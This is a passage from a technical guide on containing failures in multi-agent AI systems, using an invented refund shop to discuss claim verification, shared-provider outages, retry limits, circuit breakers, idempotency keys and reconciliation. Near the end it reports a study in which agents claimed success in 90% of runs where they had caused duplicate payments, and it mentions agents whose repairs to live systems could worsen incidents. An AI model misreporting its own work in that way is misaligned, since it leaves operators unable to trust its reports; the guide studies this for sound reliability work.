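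Xie and colleagues built a defence that intercepts each message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

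The defence's mode determines how it handles claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The light mode forwards them labelled as uncertain. The balanced mode verifies them only if they come from influential agents, such as a manager or an agent that summarizes others' work, and the strict mode verifies them all. The defence verifies claims using a language model and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

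The researchers compared the three modes with agents that review their own messages, a guard that restricts which agent may act next, and AGrail, an existing guardrail that screens whole messages. The results are averages over three frameworks and three styles of attack.

| Defence | Error kept out of the final result | Usable result without the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
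| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checks, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on the order of agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the guard on the order of agents blocked most errors but rarely left a usable result. A team that measured only how many errors got through would have missed this. The light mode gave most of the strict mode's benefit while using little more than a third of the tokens.

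Some individual results were weaker than the averages suggest. In one framework, the light mode kept out a false claim presented as company policy only 58.3% of the time. The researchers' knowledge base also made verification easier than it would be in many businesses. The claim "in transit" won't contradict anything the shop has confirmed, so the defence would need a second source, such as the carrier's website, to detect that it is false.

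Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the strict defence to see which ones mattered. When it could still detect false claims but couldn't block or return them, it kept the error out 3.1% of the time, barely more than the 2.2% without any defence, so a check that only logs a warning will do little to stop a cascade. This version still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

Reid and colleagues (2026) mainly recommend replacing free text between agents with a form that has fixed fields. If the intake agent leaves the order number blank, ordinary code can send the form back. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a wrong order number in the right format will still pass. The shop could add a few lines of code that compare the number in the payment request with the customer's original email. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on anything the decision agent wrote.

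Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA can help choose which agent should receive extra information. They gave documents relevant to each question either to every agent or to one agent selected using REPA. Giving them to one agent used 55–60% as many tokens. Accuracy was 2 percentage points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with the third. Giving documents to one carefully chosen agent can thus work nearly as well as giving them to all, though a team would have to confirm this for its own model.

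The shop can check the whole analysis by planting one error in an isolated copy of its system and letting it run. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report proposes this test for the imagined manufacturer. Testers would inject the single figure 105K, add up the cost of everything that followed, and time how long a manager took to trace the problem to its source. If the error turns up somewhere the graph doesn't predict, the graph is missing a link.

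### Signs of bad work

Some analyses trace only crashes. Every path ends with an agent stopping or a request timing out, so the analyst concludes that a failure in the tracking server spreads no further than the decision agent. A reviewer can test such an analysis by choosing one false value, such as "in transit" for a parcel that has arrived, and asking the team to follow it to a payment.

The graph may also leave out shared memory. The reviewer should ask for a list of the files, notes and conversation histories that more than one agent can read, then check whether each is in the graph. The team can also write a harmless random codeword into a store and watch for it in the agents' outputs, much as Xie and colleagues did to measure spread when they calibrated their model. An agent can read a note without repeating the codeword, so access logs are better evidence if they exist.

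The analysis should keep the link beyond a reviewer agent at full strength until someone has planted errors upstream of the reviewer and counted how many get through. This applies even when a team's diagram shows the reviewer stopping every error, as these diagrams often do.

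## Failures shared by several agents through common providers

Suppose the refund shop adds an agent that answers questions on its website. This agent and the refund agents never exchange messages or read the same notes, so an error can't pass between them. But if they all use the same model provider, an outage there stops them all. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several components at once, sometimes including ones meant to back each other up.

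The shared component may also be a cloud region (a group of data centres in one area), an identity service or a code library. If every agent uses the same MCP client, installing a faulty update can stop all of them from calling tools. Agents that share a model can also make the same mistakes. A reviewer agent that runs on the same model as the decision agent may well misread the refund policy in the same way, without triggering an alert.

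### The cost of a little sharing

Suppose two model providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and an agent can use either. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Reliability engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model. It divides each provider's unavailability *q* into a fraction *β* that comes from causes affecting both providers and a remainder that is independent. The time during which both are down is then:

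*U* = *β* × *q* + ((1 − *β*) × *q*)²

If a tenth of the failure probability comes from shared causes, *U* is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the value for independent failures, and shared causes account for more than 90% of it.

| Shared fraction *β* | Both providers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 5.2 |
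| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 18 |

The second provider still cuts the total here from 88 hours to 9.5. If the shared causes disable all three, adding a third would reduce it only to 8.8 hours, whereas halving *β* would reduce it to 5.2.

The value of *β* is unknown. If one provider has had 20 outages of similar length and the other shared the cause of two of them, the best estimate of *β* is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That range corresponds to between 2 and 28 hours of downtime a year. The model is therefore more useful for showing that shared causes matter than for predicting downtime.

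### Five outages

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a timing bug in the software that maintained the network addresses of the DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Three copies of a program updated these addresses by applying a series of plans. One copy fell behind and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region. The copies ran in separate zones so that losing one zone wouldn't stop the updates, but the bug could occur only with more than one copy running, so the redundancy was part of the cause.

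Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but new virtual servers didn't start normally until the next afternoon. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. An agent on one of them might have kept working, while an agent that needed a new server for each task would have stopped.

Anthropic's outage of 2 June 2026 is much less well documented. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) gives a start time of 06:04 UTC and lists the Claude API and Claude Code among the affected products. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), which reproduces the full series of updates, gives a duration of 5 hours and 44 minutes. The updates give no cause. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy, reports that business systems calling the API received large numbers of server errors.

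An outage on 23 July 2026 shows how a fault can spread through suppliers. Microsoft was repairing one optical network device in Azure's West US region when a defect in its planning software expanded the repair to every such device carrying traffic out of one data centre, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). The safety check that should have prevented this tested the devices one at a time and did not account for isolating them all at once. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 4 hours and 57 minutes and that 19 services from other companies failed with it. Sixteen of them still had open incidents after Azure recovered.

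OpenAI (2026) reports that errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its API all began in the same minute, because network maintenance failed at an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider was very likely Azure, which had an outage with the same cause at the same time. OpenAI needed 6 hours and 42 minutes to recover, partly because the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then cut off connections in more regions. MongoDB's *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) describes connection failures in customers' databases during the same outage. A shop that used an OpenAI model and a MongoDB database in West US could therefore have lost both because of the same failed maintenance.

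Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that an update to GPT-5.2 in March turned on settings that the software running the model didn't support. Requests to that model failed in seven regions, from Australia to Sweden, over 20 hours and 12 minutes. Using several regions would have been no defence, but a second GPT model on Azure would have helped, because the others were unaffected. Some failed requests returned the code for a badly formed request, which Microsoft's monitoring had attributed to customers' own mistakes. An agent's software could easily treat the code the same way and never switch to a backup.

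Rival model providers came closest to failing together on 3 September 2026, when outages at Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI overlapped. Several Claude models returned errors from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates. Grok was down for three and a half hours from about 13:30. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes SpaceXAI's apology for an outage at a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, but it described its fault only as an infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from 14:43 to 15:17. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no public information confirms a shared cause.

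A link between the Grok and Claude outages is plausible but unproven, and OpenAI's outage may have been a coincidence. Cursor, a coding tool that offers a choice of models from several providers, still had problems that day, which it attributed to Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

None of the causes these companies have published was a bad decision by an AI system, but AI may still indirectly make shared outages more common. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, links several outages in November to a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If two suppliers install the same faulty patch in the same week, they may well fail together.

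### Looking beneath the supplier's name

Competing suppliers may buy computing capacity from the same company. Willison (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Google have bought capacity from xAI, the developer of Grok. The trade publication Capacity reports that Anthropic also has deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These contracts don't show where a particular request runs, so they are a reason to ask about shared infrastructure but don't prove that two models would fail together.

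The shop can start by adding a column to its inventory for each thing that suppliers might share, then reading down each column. The entries here are invented.

| Component | Cloud region | Where the agents get the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Main model provider | Cloud A, west | Password store in Cloud A, west |
| Backup model provider | Cloud B, east | Password store in Cloud A, west |
| Order database | Cloud A, west | Identity service |
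| Tracking server | Cloud A, west | Identity service |
| Identity service | Cloud A, west | – |

The backup model runs in another company's cloud, but the agents can't use it if Cloud A's western region is down, because they fetch its key from there. Each shared item should have its own row in the ranking of failures, with the combined loss from everything that stops, so that one severe outage isn't listed as five modest ones.

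It's better to ask a supplier which outside services have to work for a request to succeed, and where each of those runs, than to ask only where its own service runs. During the AWS outage, customers of Redshift, a data warehouse, couldn't run queries with one common type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift was looking up user groups through a service in Northern Virginia. A supplier could truthfully have said that its Redshift database was in Europe and still have been affected. Identity services need particular attention. In February, some Azure customers in both East US and West US had trouble obtaining the tokens their software used to log in, for nearly six hours, while Microsoft was recovering from an earlier fault.

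Outage histories can reveal shared providers that suppliers haven't disclosed, if the analyst converts all times to one time zone. OpenAI and Anthropic each date an outage to 2 June 2026, but OpenAI's began at 9:46 p.m. Pacific time, about 17 hours after Anthropic's had ended. Start times on status pages are also unreliable. Barua found that some suppliers acknowledged the July outage within minutes and others took more than three hours, so the shop's own monitoring is better evidence.

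A shared fault can cause different symptoms in different products. OpenAI (2026) traced three symptoms of its June outage to one configuration change that overloaded shared equipment. The API was slow, ChatGPT users couldn't log in, and Codex rejected requests as though customers had sent too many. A team using all three products might have spent an hour investigating three separate problems.

### Repair tools that need what they repair

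In the July outage, Azure's automatic recovery system detected the failed devices and tried repeatedly to restore them, but couldn't because it needed the connection that the devices had cut. This is a circular dependency, in which repairing a service requires that service to be working. In October, AWS's engineers also had to repair some of their internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery.

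Companies create new loops of this kind when they use agents to fix outages. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to make agents the first to respond, with permission to change live systems. Hochstein worries most about an agent whose failed repairs make an incident worse before anyone calls a person. A team that has stopped practising manual repairs would also be in trouble if its agent couldn't start.

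To find the loops, the shop can run the blast-radius search in the opposite direction, beginning with everything the repair agent needs to start, log in, read its instructions and act. If the search reaches a service that the agent is supposed to repair, there is a loop. Suppose the agent's job is to restart the identity service. The agent calls a model through a gateway, the gateway fetches a key from the password store, and the password store checks the agent's identity with the identity service. None of the four owners would notice this four-step loop by looking only at their own system.

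Some circular dependencies appear only after a delay. An agent with a valid token may keep working for an hour after the identity service fails, then lose access halfway through the repair. Redshift had a similar problem during the October outage, when credentials on some machines expired. Its automation responded by trying to replace the machines, but AWS couldn't start new ones. The last affected clusters didn't recover until the early morning of 21 October.

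A test should therefore start the repair agent with no saved tokens or addresses, in an isolated copy of the system where the broken service is unreachable. The shop needs a way around any loop it doesn't remove, such as a separate emergency login and written instructions stored outside the affected cloud. It also needs staff who have used them recently.

### Whether a second model provider is worth it

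A second provider lets agents keep working when the first has an outage, which can last several hours, or permanently withdraws a model. Willison mentions that xAI gave two weeks' notice before shutting down Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models. A team that has already tested an alternative can switch in that time, but one that hasn't will probably have to switch without enough testing.

The drawback of a backup model is that it will behave differently from the main one. Thoughtworks warns that a team needs a set of tests for every model it might use, which adds complexity. Prompts tuned on one model may work badly on the other, and each change to a prompt or tool needs testing on both. In fault tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro when nothing failed but fell behind when the first call to a tool returned an error and the prompt gave no warning. A backup therefore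 needs its own fault tests. Those tests compared whole runs and didn't measure what happens when an agent switches models during a task, which could be worse.

The refund shop loses about $400 in a two-hour outage, during which 83 requests arrive. If the backup gets 6 percentage points fewer of them right, it makes five more mistakes at $40 each, or $200. At 12 points, the mistakes cost as much as waiting for the outage to end. With ten such outages a year, a backup could save at most $4,000. A 6-point drop reduces that to $2,000, which a few days of an engineer's time would use up.

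The calculation changes for long outages. The shop decided earlier that it could do without its model provider for at most 20 hours, and the GPT-5.2 incident lasted slightly longer. The shop could sensibly let requests wait during short outages and keep a tested backup for long ones. A company whose agent talks to customers live can't ask them to wait, so it has a much stronger case for switching at once.

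Thoughtworks also suggests getting the same model from another host. The prompts then need far less retesting, though the shop should still compare the two versions. However, the two hosts may have hidden dependencies in common. Someone who moved from OpenAI's own API to Azure's West US region on 23 July would probably have hit the same fault.

### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators face this problem on a larger scale, since many banks could fail together if they rely on the same few suppliers. DORA, the European law discussed earlier, requires each covered firm to keep a register of its contracts for IT services. For critical functions, the register also includes important subcontractors, so a firm that completes it carefully will have much of what it needs to find hidden dependencies on the same provider.

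European supervisors use the registers to designate critical providers, which they then oversee directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank using a GPT model was therefore buying from a designated provider if it went through Azure, but not if it went through OpenAI. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend using a designated provider's service. Such an order would be a common-cause failure for the affected firms, so banks should plan for one.

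The United Kingdom has had rules for "critical third parties" since January 2025, but they bind only companies that the Treasury designates. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted that the Treasury had designated none and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury's designations can change, so an auditor should check the current list before assuming that anyone supervises a particular AI provider.

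### Backups that fail with the original

A backup that shares the primary's cloud region or login is the clearest sign of bad work. A reviewer can ask the team to start the backup in a test environment where everything in the primary's region is unreachable, including the password store. Diagrams can't replace this test because they rarely show where a key is kept.

An availability figure with many nines often comes from multiplying two providers' failure rates. The reviewer should ask what value of *β* the team assumed. A team that doesn't recognize the question has implicitly set *β* to zero by treating the providers' failures as independent.

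It also matters what would make the agents switch to a backup. In October, AWS's support site moved to another region as intended, but a subsystem that held account information began returning invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if it returned errors, but not if it returned invalid answers.

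## Containing outages and half-finished actions

A backup is only one way to cope with a failed dependency. The refund shop needs a plan for each dependency that covers when to retry, when to stop calling it and what to do instead. Payments need extra care when a reply goes missing.

### How retries turn a fault into an overload

Overload often triggers retries, which then make it worse, as the AWS engineer Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out.

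Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If the tracking server's code library, a gateway and the shop's agent software each try a failed call three times, one lookup becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. A developer writing for DZone describes a partial outage caused this way, in which one click produced between 9 and 27 calls to an inventory service that had only slowed down.

The model can multiply the number of calls again by repeating failed requests. In all three agent frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested, the model decides whether to repeat a failed tool call, and a run can last 25 to 40 steps. A model that requests the tracking tool twelve times in a row, as one did in their tests, could cause 12 × 27 = 324 calls. An ordinary retry limit doesn't prevent this, because it counts repeats of one request and the model generates a new request each time. The shop should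 therefore also limit the total number of calls to each tool per claim, regardless of wording.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured how retries keep a model server overloaded. They sent calls at 60% of the server's capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then lowered it. Without retries, service for their main test model returned to normal within eight to nine minutes. With up to three retries per call, none of the calls sent in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer. If every attempt times out, each call is sent four times and a 60% load becomes 240%, so the server can't catch up.

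Cancelling the server's work on abandoned calls didn't restore service, and only 12–38% of the calls sent after the surge got an answer. The server typically started processing a retry less than half a second before that retry timed out. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts did restore service, but many calls from the surge never got an answer. When each retry was attached to the work already under way for the same call, every call got an answer, though some answers were late. The tests used fairly small models on a single graphics processor, so the exact figures won't apply to a large provider.

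### Deadlines, retry budgets and backoff

A deadline limits how long one claim can occupy the system. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends setting it once, at the start, and passing on the remaining time. If a claim has 60 seconds and the decision agent has used 45, the tracking server gets 15. With a fixed limit of 30 seconds, the server could still be working on the claim after the agent had stopped waiting.

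AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests setting the time limit for a single call by deciding what share of healthy calls it is acceptable to cut off. If that share is 0.1%, the limit is the time within which 99.9% of healthy calls finish. The shop should allow longer for payments, because each payment call that times out too early leaves it unsure whether money has moved.

A retry budget limits retries across all claims. Google's example is 60 retries a minute for each running program. AWS uses a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token, and retries slow to a fixed rate when the bucket is empty. For a service with little traffic, such as the tracking server, a fixed number works better than a percentage.

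Backoff lengthens the wait between retries. A common rule picks the wait before retry number *n* at random:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2ⁿ⁻¹))

With a base of one second and a cap of 30, the longest possible waits between attempts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds. The random part of each wait, called jitter, prevents agents that failed at the same moment from all retrying at once.

Only one layer should retry failed calls, and it should usually be ordinary code rather than the model. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying after a permanent error, such as a missing file, uses up an agent's budget without producing new evidence. A failed attempt also stays in the model's context, and *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) calculates that clearing the context before retrying reduces the number of attempts needed. Clearing it is reasonable for lookups but dangerous after a payment whose outcome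 is unknown, because the deleted text may be the agent's only record of having sent the money.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code between an agent and a tool that stops calls to the tool while the tool keeps failing. The thresholds in the table are examples from AWS's 2026 guidance for agents, *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*.

| State | What the breaker does | When it changes state |
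|---|---|---|
| Closed | Lets calls through | Opens if 50% of calls in 60 seconds return errors, or five calls in a row time out |
| Open | Refuses calls at once | Becomes half-open after 30 seconds |
| Half-open | Lets a trial call through | Closes if the call succeeds; opens again if it fails |

The guidance describes circuit breakers as the single most effective control against cascading failure. The AWS article on retries warns that breakers add a second mode of operation that is difficult to test and can slow recovery, and it favors limiting retries with a token bucket. A token bucket may be enough to protect an overloaded server, but an agent benefits more from a breaker because it gets a clear message that the tool is unavailable instead of using up time and model tokens on repeated timeouts.

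The example thresholds wouldn't suit the shop's tracking server, which receives a call about every seven minutes if nothing retries. A 60-second window would usually contain at most one call, so a single error would open the breaker. Five timeouts in a row would take about half an hour to accumulate. The 30 seconds would have passed before the next claim arrived, so the breaker would let the call through. The shop should instead base the breaker on the last five or ten calls and have a small program send a test query every minute.

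The breaker also stays closed if the server returns "in transit" for parcels that have arrived, because those calls succeed. The shop could set the breaker to open whenever the latest update for any parcel is more than a few hours old, which would suggest that the carrier's data feed has stopped. For payments, the trial call should look up an old refund, not issue a new one.

### Separate pools, queues and spending limits

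One slow dependency can use up resources that everything else needs. In Google's example, a service has 1,000 threads, each of which handles one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, and each takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests stop finishing and hold their threads until a 100-second deadline. Those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail, although only 5% had a fault.

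Separate pools prevent this. If the decision agent can work on ten claims at once, the shop might allow at most three of them to wait for the tracking server. That leaves room for at least seven claims that don't need the server.

Queues need limits too. Google recommends short queues inside a server with steady traffic, so that the server rejects excess work early. It also suggests serving the newest requests first when the users who sent older ones have probably given up. But refund claims can wait a day, so the shop should store them outside the agents and process the oldest first. It should also merge repeated emails about the same order, because customers who hear nothing will write again.

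Spending limits cap the damage when other controls fail. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes agents whose retries use up a customer's whole token allowance without completing any work. The shop needs one limit on tokens per claim and another on refunds. It normally refunds about $1,700 an hour, so a limit of $5,000 an hour would stop a runaway loop. But that limit wouldn't catch a fifth of refunds going out twice, which would add only $330 an hour. Capping each order's total refunds at what the customer paid would catch many of these duplicates, provided the shop counts refunds with unknown outcomes as paid.

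### What each fallback risks

A fallback is what the system does when a dependency remains unavailable.

| Fallback | Main risk | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A backlog and impatient customers | Delay costs little |
| Use a cached value | The value is out of date and nothing signals this | The value changes slowly and carries its date |
| Switch to another service | Different answers, or a repeat of something the original service has already done | Lookups, with a service the shop uses regularly |
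| Hand to a person | Staff fall behind and approve without checking | Few cases, and staff have their own source |
| Stop | Nobody gets a refund | A wrong action is worse than none |

A cached value can turn a visible outage into a silent failure. In the invented fault test, an error message from the tracking server cost the shop an extra $40 a day in wrong refunds. If an engineer added a fallback that returned the last known parcel status whenever the server was down, a dashboard that counts failed tool calls would show an improvement. But the decision agent would get the same outdated statuses as in that test, and the extra cost would rise to $640 a day, or $1,380 if the statuses came without the time of the last update.

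A fallback can also spread an outage. An AWS essay on avoiding fallbacks describes a failure of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The web servers kept delivery estimates in caches and fell back to querying a database directly if a cache failed. When all the caches failed at around the same time, the queries locked up the database. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database.

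The essay says that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, partly because they run so rarely that bugs stay hidden for months or years. But Amazon's guidance for agents recommends a chain of fallbacks from the main tool to a second one, then to reduced service, then to a person. The two are compatible if the shop uses its fallbacks regularly. For example, staff could check a few parcels on the carrier's website every day, even when the tracking server works.

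| Dependency | Suitable fallback | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Wait, and use a tested backup in a long outage | Letting an untested model approve refunds |
| Identity service | Wait and alert staff | Giving agents an administrator's password |
| Order database | Wait | An old copy that omits recent cancellations |
| Tracking server | Staff check the carrier's website | A cached status |
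| Policy documents | Yesterday's copy, marked with its date | The model's memory of typical refund policies |
| Payment service | Stop, then look up unfinished refunds | A second payment company, which can't tell what the original one has paid |
| Ledger | Stop payments | Paying now and recording later |
| Human approver | Wait, or ask a named deputy | Automatic approval after a time limit |

Staff have limited time to take over the agent's work when a service fails. At five minutes each, the 200 claims a day that depend on the tracking server would take them about 17 hours. All 1,000 requests would take about 83 hours, so the shop should let requests wait when the model provider is down.

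### When the reply to a payment never arrives

Lost payment confirmations had the highest expected yearly loss in the shop's ranking. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) analyse such cases using an effect history, which separates events in the outside world from the software's observations of them. The table applies this to a $40 refund.

| Step | What happens in the world | What the payment agent observes |
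|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment service receives the request | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The customer receives $40 | Nothing yet |
| 3 | The network loses the reply | A timeout, so the outcome is unknown |
| 4 | The agent sends the refund again | Nothing yet |
| 5 | The customer receives another $40 | Success |

After step 3, the agent can go wrong in three ways. Sending the refund again risks what Trofimov and Novikov call a duplicated effect. Marking the claim as paid risks a missing effect, because the request may never have arrived. Reversing the payment risks an orphaned compensation, because if no refund went out, the shop would be charging the customer $40 it has no right to.

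When a failure leaves the outcome of a joint transaction unclear, the participating databases run a recovery procedure that eventually settles it. An outside tool usually has no such procedure, so the outcome of an interrupted request stays unknown unless the tool lets the agent check it or safely repeat the request.

### Suppressing duplicates with idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $40 isn't. An idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to the request, can make a payment safe to repeat because the service acts at most once on each label.

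Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it helps prevent duplicates, but it isn't enough. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and other services. When an action had succeeded but its reply was lost, six of the strongest models checked for the result and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same six caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and both took effect. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

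Li proves that no amount of checking lets an agent guarantee that a task is completed without risking a duplicate, unless there is a limit on how long a request may be in transit. Suppose an agent always completes the task within an hour if the original request is lost, which requires sending it again. If the original is instead delayed by more than an hour, every check during that hour gives the same answer as if it had been lost. The agent therefore sends the request again and causes a duplicate.

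Waiting is a good solution only if the delay is short and the agent knows how long it can last. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, when agents waited up to an hour before checking, they completed tasks exactly once in 84% of runs. With software that attached keys automatically, they did so in 94% of runs, and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50.

Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across four models. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that wording alone can cause such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely with the original key in all 40 trials when the prompt contained no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger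 models made no mistakes. Ordinary code should create and attach the key, so that the model never has to choose one.

The key must also stay the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combined keys with a check before each retry. In tests of one small model, with 25 runs per condition, this cut duplicates in one task from 72% to 20% of runs at the highest fault rate. But the paper's formula for the key includes the agent's name and a block of time. If another agent takes over, or the retry falls in the next time block, the key changes and the payment service will treat the retry as a new refund. The shop should instead derive the key from the claim number and the refund's place within the claim, which don't change.

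### Reconciliation

Preventing a duplicate doesn't necessarily show whether the original action worked. Reconciliation determines this by comparing the agent's records with the service's.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two separately by interrupting simulated tool actions with ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just before or after an action took effect. The actions added an alert, updated a support ticket or moved a case to its next stage. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, and counted effects in the target's records.

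The simplest configuration carried out every action it received. Another rejected actions that lacked valid authorization, and a third also kept a permanent log. The full configuration recorded each action in a ledger before sending it, used keys that the target honoured, checked the target's records after a crash, and sealed its own records against tampering.

In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full configuration repeated no effects, while each simpler configuration repeated effects in 117. Without reconciliation, the full configuration still repeated none, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Removing the ledger features instead left all 170 completed actions without a final record and reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200.

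Later tests with lost or delayed replies gave similar results, with repeated effects in 0 of 100 trials, compared with 66 for each simpler configuration. The simpler configurations never moved a case twice, because the target first checked the case's current stage. The shop could ask for a similar condition on refunds, such as "pay only if this claim is unpaid".

The full configuration handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest, 3.0 instead of 20.6 on Windows and 42 instead of 319 on Linux. Even three a second is about 259,000 a day, far more than the shop's 1,000, so the shop could easily accept the slowdown. More awkwardly, the full configuration didn't mark an action as complete unless its evidence was saved. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

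The trials show clearly that preventing duplicates and resolving doubts are separate functions. But their counts can't be used to predict how often a live payment system would fail, because the trials reused 24 invented cases on single machines and Xu built every configuration.

### Compensation

Compensation is a new action that counteracts an effect which did happen, such as cancelling a refund during a holding period.

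| Mechanism | What it does | What it needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate suppression | Stops a repeated request from paying twice | The same key each time, and a service that honours it | Always reveal whether the original request worked |
| Reconciliation | Finds out what happened | Reliable records at the service | Correct a wrong payment |
| Compensation | Counteracts a wrong payment | A known outcome and a working reverse action | Undo what others have done in response |

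The shop should reconcile before it compensates, or use a command that does both, such as "cancel this refund if it exists". Even a successful cancellation may come too late. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. The supplier's action still stands after the withdrawal.

They also argue that software outside a set of tools can't make several irreversible actions happen all together or not at all. A crash may leave a refund paid but not recorded, or recorded but not paid. The shop can at least choose an order that makes any unfinished work easy to find:

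1. Record the claim number, amount and key in the ledger as "sending".
2. Send the refund with that key.
3. If no reply arrives, look up the key at the payment service and record the refund as paid if it is there.
4. If it isn't there, send the refund again with the same key.
5. Email the customer only after the ledger says "paid".

Step 4 reuses the key because "not found" doesn't prove that the original request failed. Liu and colleagues explain that the request may still be running, or the records may be out of date. Services may also discard keys after a time, which was 24 hours in the researchers' tests. An outage of 20 hours, the longest the shop can tolerate, would leave little time to retry safely. Once the key expires, a person should contact the payment company.

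The shop can't learn from MCP whether a tool supports any of this. MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no field for a key, a way to check an outcome, or a reverse action. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had no labels. The shop has to ask the server's owner and then test whether the tool works as the owner says.

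### Signs of bad work

A circuit breaker that has never opened in a test may have thresholds that failures can't reach. A reviewer should ask when it was last tested, then set up a copy of the tool that returns errors and check that calls stop and that they resume once the copy recovers.

Fallbacks that nobody has run are just as doubtful. Google warns that code that never runs often doesn't work. Untested manual fallbacks often fail too. For example, the employee who is supposed to check parcels by hand may no longer have a login for the carrier's website.

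The worst warning sign is an automatic retry on an action that can't safely be repeated. The reviewer should list every tool that changes something and ask what would happen if it ran twice. Retries may come from a library's default settings, so the team may not know about them. According to Zhang and Wang, for example, OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default. In Li's tests, hidden retries cut the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

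To test payments, the reviewer can discard the reply to one refund request, delay another request by 90 seconds, and then count the payments recorded by a stand-in payment service. The agent's report is not enough, because agents in Li's study reported success in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate.

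## Containing wrong data that other agents have already used

A circuit breaker responds to failed calls, so it doesn't help when a tool returns plausible wrong values. Even if an employee notices the problem and switches the tool off, the values it has already returned remain in other agents' messages, notes and decisions. In the refund shop, the payment agent would keep paying refunds that the decision agent had approved because of a false "in transit" status.

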